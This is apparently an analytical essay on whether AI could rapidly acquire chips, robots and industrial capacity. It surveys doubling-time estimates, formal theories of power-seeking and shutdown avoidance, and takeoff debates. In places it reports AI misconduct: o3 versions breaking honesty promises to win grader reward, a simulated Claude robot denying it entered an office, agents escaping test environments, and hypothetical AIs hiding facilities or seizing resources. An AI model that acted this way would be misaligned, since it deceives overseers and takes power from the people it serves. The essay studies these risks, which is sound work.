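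The essay concludes that with current physical technology and abundant AI labour, the number of robots might double in about a year. Elsewhere it is more cautious, saying that the first doublings would probably take a few years rather than months or decades. Output of smartphones, solar panels and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was high, so doubling in a few years would be unusual for heavy industry but not unheard of.

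A commenter reached a similar answer using physics. Making a kilogram of industrial equipment takes about 100 million joules, and the equipment handles between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram. At 10 watts, a kilogram of machinery needs 10 million seconds, or about four months, to process enough energy to make another kilogram. At 1 watt, it needs about three years. The calculation assumes that every machine runs all the time, whereas today an excavator may sit idle most of the time between jobs.

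Suppose the world had one million general-purpose robots. Reaching one billion would take about ten doublings, because 2^10 = 1,024. The time this would take depends entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | From one million to one billion robots |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |
| 6 years | 60 years |
| 8 years (industrial robots at the 2024 growth rate) | 80 years |

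The doubling time depends heavily on how much output is reinvested. People today consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces and reinvest one-fifth. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if this continued, doublings would take five times as long as they estimate. A doubling time of one year would become five years, and a further one-year delay would make it six.

Even if the number of robots doubled every year, one million would become only about 1.2 million after three months. Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to lag behind AI software because of this slow start. A developer can copy a new model to other machines almost at once, but every new robot needs its own motors, batteries and metal. In their scenario, AI labour becomes abundant before the physical economy catches up.

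### The estimate from US industry tables

Binder estimated the doubling time from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points.

Binder used the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, with companion tables of the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. For each industry, its output must cover three things:

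output = materials that all industries use up + replacements for worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate at which every industry can meet this condition at once. Suppose that in a simplified economy with one product, $100 of equipment makes $150 of goods in a year. The economy uses up $60 as materials and $10 to replace worn-out machines, so $80 is left. If all of it becomes new equipment, the economy grows by 80 percent a year and doubles in about 14 months. If people consume half of the $80, the economy grows by 40 percent a year and doubles in about two years.

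With the real figures, a fully automated economy using 2017 American methods could double its output about once a year. Tables for other advanced countries give similar results. With construction delays included, the doubling time is still well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Binder estimates that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and their chips would make little difference, because they are a small part of total output.

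That last result deserves some caution because it depends on how much computing power a robot needs. If each robot needed constant use of one H100e, a billion robots would need 50 times as many H100e as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Making those chips would require factories and running them would require power, both of which are already in short supply.

The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for one of their two methods, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Both estimates also describe what could happen after AI had automated all the work involved. Binder says that current systems are not close to doing everything people can do, and that attempts to automate his own job have failed.

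Yearly doubling also wouldn't start straight away. Binder modelled the transition from today's economy, which makes many consumer goods but few autonomous robots or the tools needed to build them. In this model, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Meanwhile, physical goods become more expensive and factories might hire more people.

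### Very small machines

The third stage uses machines that build things molecule by molecule. Davidson and Hadshar expect much faster doubling in this stage, partly because some living things already double quickly. Fruit flies can double their total mass in one to three days, and duckweed, a tiny floating plant, takes 1.3 to 4.5 days.

They also extrapolate from how manufacturing gets cheaper with practice, and estimate that production must grow between tenfold and 100,000-fold to cut the doubling time by a factor of ten. Then they ask how far production could grow before energy limited it. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reaches the Earth. Five percent of it could run 10^14 humanoid robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does. That is a billion times as many as manufacturers have ever made, or nine tenfold increases.

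If each tenfold cut in the doubling time needs three of those increases, the doubling time falls from a year to a few hours. If it needs five, it falls to a few days. If one were enough, it would fall to less than a second, which no factory could achieve. That last result shows how little weight an extrapolation across nine tenfold increases can bear. Davidson and Hadshar settle on days or weeks, in line with the biological examples, and warn that any kind of equipment that improved more slowly could hold everything back. Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling in the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*

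Several readers of the essay thought a superintelligent AI would skip the robots. One suspected that it could start building at the molecular scale with a single laboratory and a few days. Davidson and Hadshar accept some chance that AI would go straight to very small machines, but their scenario starts with AI at the level of top human experts. An AI that could design such machines in days would already be far beyond that level, so acquiring the machines couldn't explain how it got that far.

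Another commenter questioned whether being small would make machines grow quickly. Most living things eat food that contains ready-made building blocks, so they need only about a million joules to grow a kilogram of tissue, a hundredth of what industry needs to make a kilogram of equipment. Machines that had to extract metal from rock would lack this advantage. Davidson and Hadshar replied that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in days. The commenter answered that duckweed takes in carbon from the air and dissolved minerals from water, which is much easier than crushing and melting rock. On that view, very small machines might grow quickly if they were made of the same elements as plants, but more slowly if they needed other metals.

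### What could slow the doublings

A common objection is that the supply of raw materials would limit how fast industry could expand. One commenter wrote that finding a mineral deposit and showing that it is worth mining takes more than a decade. Planning and environmental permits then take another 1.8 years, and construction takes 2.6. A mine also has to be where the minerals are, unlike a robot factory, which can go almost anywhere.

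Davidson and Hadshar reply that their estimate already includes the cost of materials, because it covers all the equipment in the economy, including mining equipment. A three-year wait for new mines doesn't limit everything else to doubling every three years. If the number of robots doubled every year, builders could make each new group of mines eight times as large as the last. Binder adds that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only a little.

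The reply works if somebody plans the mines three years ahead and already knows where the minerals are. It is weaker for the first few years, when new factories would have to outbid other buyers for metal from existing mines. Mining's small share of output suggests that its cost would be manageable, but shortages could still cause delays, as they have with memory chips.

Energy also limits how fast a factory could copy itself. A solar panel takes between one and four years to produce as much energy as was used to make it, and a wind turbine takes about half a year. New panels can immediately help power the production of more, so a stock of panels that each take one year could double in about eight months if all their energy went into making more panels. That is slightly faster than the one-year minimum a commenter proposed for a solar-powered factory to copy itself. But the panels would also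 have to supply the energy to make the rest of the factory, and batteries for cloudy weather.

Another reader replied that physics doesn't require a doubling to take a year, since duckweed doubles much faster, and that better technology could shorten the payback time. That may eventually be true, but the first doublings would have to rely on something close to today's panels. They could also use existing power stations, coal and gas. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

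A few tasks that robots can't do could also delay the rest of production. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could move to that task. This assumes they could learn it. Former cashiers and drivers could quickly learn to load dishwashers, which robots still can't do reliably, but not all of them could quickly learn to repair a lithography machine. A commenter added that factories depend on knowledge nobody has written down, such as which screw to tighten before starting a particular machine, and that an AI would have to collect it on site.

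Safety is a related problem. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as text and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text, but with a robot they often misread their surroundings. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The experiments were meant to provoke failures, so such errors would be much rarer in normal use. They still give regulators a good reason to restrict robots near people, though such rules would matter less in fenced-off factories, where most of an industrial explosion would take place.

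Factories also need land and official permission. Davidson and Hadshar leave out human obstacles to keep their calculation simple, so their one-year figure is an estimate of what is physically possible, not a forecast. Binder expects regulation to slow the process but thinks it would be very hard to stop, because a state or country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't. One commenter suggested that a government could set aside a special zone where an AI ran the whole supply chain from the start. An AI acting without permission would need to hide its mines, steelworks and power stations.

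Experience could speed everything up. Goldman Sachs estimates that the cost of robots recently fell by 40 percent a year, after forecasting only 15 to 20 percent. The table applies Davidson and Hadshar's range to the growth from one million robots to one billion, assuming that each doubling takes less time than the one before:

| Growth in production that cuts the doubling time tenfold | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 6 years |
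|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2 years | 12 years |
| 1,000-fold | 4.4 years | 26 years |
| 100,000-fold | 5.8 years | 35 years |
| No improvement | 10 years | 60 years |

A commenter thought that a superintelligent AI would learn faster than these figures allow because it would need fewer experiments. Davidson and Hadshar expected this to give only a one-off gain. If the AI learned ten times as much from each robot, it would reach a given doubling time with a tenth as many robots, then improve at the same rate as before. The commenter replied that modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge at the first attempt, where earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson and Hadshar conceded that AI could continue improving past the point where people might stop, and that new methods might bring very large gains. But the first doubling would come before most of this experience had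 been gained. If that doubling took six years, reaching a billion robots would take twelve years even in the most favourable row of the table.

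## Whether an AI would seek resources

An AI that could acquire chips, data and robots might not try to. Most of the debate about whether it would try concerns the AI's own motives, not those of a person directing it, and starts from the observation that resources help with almost any goal.

Omohundro's chess-playing robot, for example, needs computing power to choose its moves and could use money to pay for chess books and tutors. It also has a reason to spread out its copies, so that losing one would matter less.

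*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will probably pursue the same intermediate ones, including survival, better technology and more resources. For example, more computers would be useful both to an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi and to one that only wanted to cure cancer. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue a goal without one, as most people do when they file their tax returns.

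### From useful to unlimited

The argument that an AI would seek resources has four steps:

1. The AI has goals and plans how to achieve them.
2. More resources would make it more likely to succeed.
3. The AI will therefore pursue more resources.
4. It will keep pursuing them without limit, even at other people's expense.

The first step is becoming easier to accept because developers are building agents that plan and carry out long tasks, though such an agent may have no goal left once it finishes its task. The second step is plausible for most goals, but Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it still needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means.

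Bostrom's critics concentrate on his move from the second step to the third, which he made with the single word "implying". Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would be useful but may not be worth the time it would take to get, especially as the attempt would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

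The fourth step is harder still. In Thorstad's version, a wide range of agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which often seek power without wanting to destroy every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people living in rival countries.

The resource-acquisition argument depends on only part of the fourth step. An AI would have to want enough chips or machines to become superhuman, and be willing to take them if nobody gave or sold them to it, but it wouldn't have to want control of the world. Someone could therefore accept Thorstad's doubts about catastrophe and still think the motive premise is true.

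### An agent that gains by taking

Two groups of researchers have tried to express the argument mathematically. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) imagine a universe divided into regions. At each moment, an agent decides what to do in each region and how to split its resources among the regions. It cares about the final state of only some regions.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves that if an agent is indifferent to a region, can extract resources from it without any lasting loss, and can use those resources to get a better result elsewhere, then every optimal plan interferes with that region. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region.

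One example is a universe made of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent gets one point for each 1 in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, and use a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It cares about one region, which has four 0s, and is indifferent to a second region, which also has four bits. If it uses only the first region, the best it can do is destroy two bits and change the other two into 1s. If it instead destroys all four bits in the second region, it can change all four 0s in the first into 1s. An agent that lost more than two points by disturbing the second region at all would leave it alone.

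If people live in the other region, the agent has no reason to spare them unless it cares what happens there. Some critics had argued that a powerful AI would prefer to trade with people, or would find so much energy in space that it could ignore the Earth. In the model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more than taking does. Plentiful resources elsewhere don't protect a region, because the agent can use both. If the agent doesn't care about the region, it spares it only when taking the resources would use up more resources than it would gain.

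These proofs are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. The agent maximises a fixed goal and is more or less omniscient, so it never wastes effort on a plan that fails. We therefore can't use the model to predict when a real system with limited knowledge would start behaving this way.

### The junction example

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) assume less about what the agent wants. In a small example that shows the main idea, an agent ends up permanently in one of three outcomes, A, B or C. It can go directly to A, or go to a junction and choose between B and C. Only the reward for the final outcome matters.

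If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each outcome has a one-in-three chance of being the best. The junction leads to two of them, so it is the best choice two times in three. If it led to 99 of 100 outcomes, it would be the best choice 99 times in 100.

Turner and colleagues reach a similar result by counting instead of using probabilities. Suppose the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign them to A, B and C. A gets the 3 in two of them, so the junction is the best choice in the other four. They prove that something like this holds for any set of rewards, provided the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other.

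They define an agent's power in a position as roughly the average reward it could obtain from there across many possible goals. If every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, an agent heading for A can expect 1/2, while an agent at the junction can choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3.

The result matters for AI safety because shutdown resembles outcome A. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, while an agent that keeps running can still reach many others. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for most reward functions, an optimal agent would avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards to the final states favour staying alive, though few of those reward assignments resemble the game's real scoring.

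The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The agent always follows the best possible policy for its rewards.
- It can observe everything relevant, and there is a finite number of states.
- The environment has the right symmetry, so that one set of options contains a copy of another.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

Trained models meet few of these conditions. Training strengthens behaviour that scored well on past tasks, which is different from calculating the best policy for a reward and following it everywhere. A model also receives information about only part of its surroundings. Turner and colleagues note that developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their proofs are about keeping options open, and they only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others'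 expense.

Thorstad objects to predicting what agents will do by counting states. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent can do nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely inside Dreamland but can never leave. The counting argument implies that most agents would go there. If that is right, designers have an easy way to neutralise a dangerous AI. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

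I find the second possibility more convincing, and it weakens the shutdown result more than it weakens the case that an AI would seek resources. An AI with 10,000 chips has more choices than one with ten, and that difference doesn't depend only on how someone draws the diagram. But the theorems don't show that getting the chips would be worthwhile.

### What happens when options have a price

In the junction example, going to the junction is free. Suppose instead that it costs an amount c, and that every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance that the junction is still the best choice is

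2/3 − c + c³/3

A penalty of 0.25 for going to the junction lowers the share of agents that would go there from 67 percent to 42 percent, so most would go straight to A. With 99 outcomes beyond the junction, the same penalty lowers the share only from 99 percent to 74 percent. A moderate penalty can therefore outweigh the advantage of a few extra options, but not of a great many.

Gallow finds no general bias towards resources. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He then proves that, for any two actions in a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If her only decision is whether to seize a data centre or continue calculating pi, she is no more likely to prefer seizing the data centre. She may care about how she spends her time as well as about the final result, so she may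 not want to interrupt her calculations.

Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. In many decisions she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. She also tends to choose actions that give her more choices later. For example, suppose there are ten prizes and she cares only about which one she gets. She can take the prize offered today and end the game, or wait and choose from the other nine tomorrow. She will wait nine times out of ten, because she takes today's prize only if she prefers it to all the others.

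This last bias is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow shows that it needn't favour survival or resources. In one game, Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and she gets the same choice each time she survives. The bias favours playing because that offers more possible choices later. Enhancing her own mind might make the future less predictable, which would count against doing so. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that only empirical work on what AI systems want can settle how dangerous they are.

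*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the original claim. In its model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and it has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the final outcomes. If one option offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk to get it. Tarsney suggests money, energy and compute as examples, but admits that treating them as useful for every possible end is a considerable idealisation.

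Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney's strongest results apply when gaining power doesn't rule out anything the agent might want, and he accepts that real choices rarely if ever meet this condition. Gallow allows the agent to care about any difference between two options, including the effort involved, so on Gallow's account gaining resources always rules out something the agent might want.

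Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options without some knowledge of the agent's goals. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving an equal chance of the other three. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table gives the best chance of a good outcome for two kinds of agent.

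| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finds three of the four outcomes good | 100% | 83% |
| Finds only one of the four outcomes good | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easily satisfied wants the power to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to satisfy wants the power to reach the best one. Neither kind of power is greater in general.

The incentive becomes much stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Few goals would make such power unattractive unless the agent expected to do very well without it or to sacrifice a lot in the attempt. Tarsney expects the thesis to be much less predictive in a world of many competing powers. An AI that gained 100,000 H100e today would be in such a world, with a small fraction of a leading developer's compute and a serious risk of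 being caught. It would have a strong incentive only if it expected this first gain to lead to far larger ones.

The motive premise could hold even if each AI system had only a modest chance of seeking resources without permission, because there will be many systems. If 100 systems each had an independent 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 percent. Copies of the same model would probably share its motives, however, so the chances for a million copies wouldn't be independent, and the copies would be more likely to all try or all refrain.

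### Limited goals and trained restraint

One safeguard is to give an AI a goal it can complete. Gallow's example is an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building better technology or hoarding resources would delay the delivery, so the AI has a reason not to do either.

Bostrom warned that giving an AI a limited goal doesn't always keep it from seeking more resources. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check its count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if the AI had nothing better to do and checking had no downside, it would never have a reason to stop.

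Even a small expense would change this. Suppose one check leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake and a second reduces it to one in a million. The second check adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the probability of success. An AI that valued success at 1,000 points would skip the second check if it required resources the AI valued at more than one point. Bostrom accepted that agents may not find it worthwhile to acquire resources if they have no easy way to do so, and that competition with equally powerful agents complicates the argument. His case for unlimited expansion assumed self-copying spacecraft that make each further gain almost free, whereas an AI that must rent chips would pay for every additional hour.

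Designers could also build an AI that satisfices, meaning it accepts any plan that meets a certain standard instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that satisficing would be safe by itself, because a plan to build a second, more ambitious AI might meet the standard.

Another approach is to train an AI not to take what belongs to others. Tarsney concedes that a strong enough aversion to seeking power could outweigh any advantage of doing so, and that real AI systems may turn out to have such values. Thorstad thinks language models already have much of the understanding they need. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

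This shows that the model could identify a good answer. It is weak evidence about how a model would act on a long task where breaking a rule might help it succeed.

### Evidence from trained systems

Simple AI systems have sometimes learned to value a resource for its own sake. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He argues that modern language models are unlikely to make this mistake, since any of them can explain why collecting keys would be pointless. He accepts that some misdirected goals may escape detection, but has yet to see an example that comes close to the kind that could cause a catastrophe.

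Language models may pursue something closer to a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this at Apollo Research and OpenAI. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. A model that wants to do what its developers intend and a model that wants to please the grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell them apart, the researchers made the two conflict:

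1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

If a model ignores what the grader wants, the documents about the grader should make little difference to its behaviour. The researchers used documents to convey the grader's preference because a model that read it in its instructions might disbelieve it or realise it was being tested.

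They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

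The tendency also appeared when nothing moral was at stake. The researchers invented preferences about coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, and tested the o3 versions on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions favoured the grader over users or developers more than earlier versions did, although the strength of the trend varied between tasks. When the documents gave users and developers conflicting preferences, with no grader involved, the results changed much less. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

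This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a motive developers didn't intend. It doesn't show how common the motive is in released models, which go through safety training. But Højmark and colleagues warn that if a model behaves well only because it thinks good behaviour earns reward, more training may change its beliefs about what graders want without changing its goal. The late o3 version was usually honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

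Pursuing a high score is also different from seeking resources. When agents at Anthropic and OpenAI left their test environments and reached outside systems in 2026, their reported aim was to do well on a test, not to accumulate resources.

An AI that seeks a high score can still have a temporary reason to acquire resources. If a developer asks an agent to train a model with the lowest possible error, the agent could improve its score by using more chips than it was supposed to. It would have no use for the extra chips once the grader had scored the work. A reward-seeking AI might therefore take resources often but in small amounts, unless its task was very long or it tried to seize control of the scoring.

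Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish this kind of AI from one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. The second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect anything it cared about. It could also have a lasting reason to acquire resources, depending on its goal.

Researchers could test for resource-seeking more directly by leaving spare chips within a model's reach and seeing whether it uses more than its task needs. But a model might leave the chips alone because it thought the testers wanted it to. Højmark and colleagues met a similar problem when they stated the grader's preference openly. Some models recognised the situation as a test, and one chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice. The experiment would be more informative if the model had no reason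 to suspect that anyone was measuring its chip use.

### When people supply the motive

An AI does not need to seek resources if people gather them for it, as developers already do with compute. A government might give an AI access to national data centres, laboratories and factories for security reasons, fearing that a rival country would do so first. The AI might simply be carrying out the tasks that officials gave it.

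Criminals could also seek more computing power for profit. If a stolen model earned more than its chips cost to rent, the group running it would have a good reason to rent more chips, and an even better one to use other people's without paying. The group could keep expanding even if the model did not seek more hardware itself.

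## How fast the whole process could run and who could respond

An AI could start new copies of itself on its developer's chips within minutes, but it would have to wait years for a new chip factory. Whether the speed premise holds therefore depends on which steps the AI needs. The table gives the shortest reasonably supported time for each step.

| Step | Shortest supported time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
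| Reassigning chips already held | Minutes for one server | Copying the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 7 minutes |
| Renting more chips | 90 seconds for a few, months for thousands | Advertised set-up time; advance bookings in early 2026 |
| Installing delivered chips | Weeks | CoreWeave at the end of 2025 |
| Making chips to an existing design | 5 to 7 months, including installation | Spare capacity at every stage |
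| Building a data centre | Just under 2 years | The largest sites, starting from empty land |
| Building a chip factory | Years | New buyers probably can't get lithography machines before 2029 |
| Running a clinical trial | 3 to 4 years | Rentosertib, from the start of its final trial to approval |
| Doubling a robot stock | 8 years at the recent rate, about 1 year in theory | Industrial robots in 2024; a fully automated economy |

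A three-year drug trial takes about a million times as long as renting a chip. Some steps can overlap. A company can order chips while builders work on the data centre that will hold them, so the two together take 24 months instead of 30. Other steps have to happen in order. For example, researchers must design a drug before they can test it.

An AI at a leading developer would grow quickly at first and then much more slowly. If OpenAI moved all its research chips to inference, it could almost immediately run about twice as many copies of the AI. The next doubling would take about six months, because the company's compute has been growing fourfold a year.

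### The slowest necessary input

When resources are complements, the scarcest one sets the pace. In the strictest case, research needs compute and experiments in fixed proportions, so

progress = the smaller of compute and experiments

with both measured relative to today. If compute grows tenfold while experiments grow by half, progress rises only to 1.5 times its old rate, and 85 percent of the chips add nothing.

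Most research is less rigid than that. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, the same increases give

1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1.5) = 2.6

Another hundredfold increase in compute would raise this only to 3.0, while doubling the number of experiments would raise it to 4.6. Compute can also make each experiment more valuable by helping an AI choose which ones to run.

One scarce ingredient can hold back even a process that doubles very quickly. In the discussion under *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a commenter imagined molecular machines that double every 100 seconds and build a million nuclear missiles in about two hours, using uranium from the sea. Another commenter pointed out how little uranium seawater contains. At the concentration that commenter gave, one bomb would need the uranium from about 2 cubic kilometres of water, and a million would need half the Mediterranean.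 (The comment itself gives 18 cubic kilometres for each bomb, which is about ten times too high.)

### A route around the slow steps

An AI might avoid much of this waiting by starting with the work that needs no factories or trials. Sotala's suggestion that it begin with the quickest fields leads to a chain of four steps:

1. Using only compute and self-checked data, an AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and programming.
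2. These skills speed up AI research.
3. Faster research produces an AI that beats people at most intellectual work, still on existing chips.
4. That AI finds ways to shorten the physical steps.

The evidence for the first step is strong, especially in mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026).

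Evidence for the second step comes mainly from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Ifeng's *Former OpenAI Researcher Changes His Mind* (2026) reports that the models' combined score on a set of tests had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. The later rate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about question difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence.

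METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed. AI alone would then have made progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast, enough to fit a decade of progress into about six years. Most of the tests had clear goals and checkable answers, so they measure progress in the fields where this route begins. They are much weaker evidence about fields that depend on slow experiments.

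Forecasters disagree mainly about the third step. The fourth step has the least direct evidence, and drugs found with AI still need years of trials.

An AI might become dangerous without the fourth step. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He gives a one-in-three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year without any slowdown. Such a system would still depend on people to power and repair its hardware.

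### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) objects that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff are circular. In one of them, an AI has two parts, and the weaker part holds back the whole system until that part passes some threshold. The system could then improve very suddenly. But it would do so within days only if the weaker part improved that fast, and Bostrom gave no reason to expect this.

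Bostrom also argues that the whole range of human intelligence may cover only a tiny part of the possible scale, so an AI could pass through that range quickly. The *Critique* answers that a short distance can still take a long time to cross. It also argues that, because human intelligence is so complex, a single missing insight is an implausible explanation for the gap between AI and superhuman ability.

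A commenter replied that any sensible measure of the distance between levels of intelligence should be at least loosely related to the time needed to cross it, and noted that narrow AI systems had often gone quickly from below human level to above it. These points make a rapid rise more plausible, but they don't establish how rapid it would be.

METR's estimate is a better answer because it compares two measured rates of progress without assuming that either is fast. But it supports a speed-up of less than threefold, whereas Bostrom's fast takeoff would take minutes to days.

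The *Critique*'s case for slow progress has also weakened. The *Critique* argued that until machines matched people, research could draw only on human-level thinking, so the usual pace of science was the right guide to future progress. AI now does a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, although it still can't do all of it.

The *Critique* is more convincing about infrastructure. To build its first advanced factory, an AI has to start with existing tools, use them to make better ones, and get permits and materials along the way. The *Critique* predicts that this would take years or decades. The construction times in the table fit that prediction better than they fit a takeoff lasting days.

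### One project against the rest of the world

Even very fast progress need not put one AI far ahead if everyone else speeds up too. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this online in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the improvements secret until it can enter most industries at once and undercut everyone. The closest real example he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually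 come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. A better mouse doesn't make its inventor much better at inventing, but an AI that is better at AI research can immediately work on its successor. Yudkowsky believed that recursivity, and the way early wins make later wins easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson didn't see why AIs would gain more from early wins than human teams do.

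They agreed on many of the factors that decide how far a winner pulls ahead. The lead is smaller if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if competitors need inputs from one another, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. Yudkowsky added that many competitors can use the same good design, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computing power could then defend it against other AIs.

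Hanson's side has good evidence from the AI industry. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and SpaceX, which both develop rival models, so they earn money when Anthropic grows. Even OpenAI used only 11 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Moonshot allegedly trained on Fable 5's answers within three months of that model's release. On Yudkowsky's side, AI is already speeding up AI research. Chips are also harder to share than ideas, because two companies can't both use the same chip at full capacity. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing at their recent rate, they will together hold half the world's compute in 2028.

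Both men could be partly right, because a fixed delay matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose rivals copy every advance three months late. At the old pace, the leader is ahead by three months of progress. At 1.7 times that pace, it is ahead by what used to take five months, and at 20 times, by what used to take five years. Gains would still spread, as Hanson expected, but the leader might be able to do a great deal before the others caught up.

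### Kokotajlo's forecast and Erdil's

The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live round of the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate in 2011. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), the firm planned to return to the question in October 2026 with a panel that included Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind.

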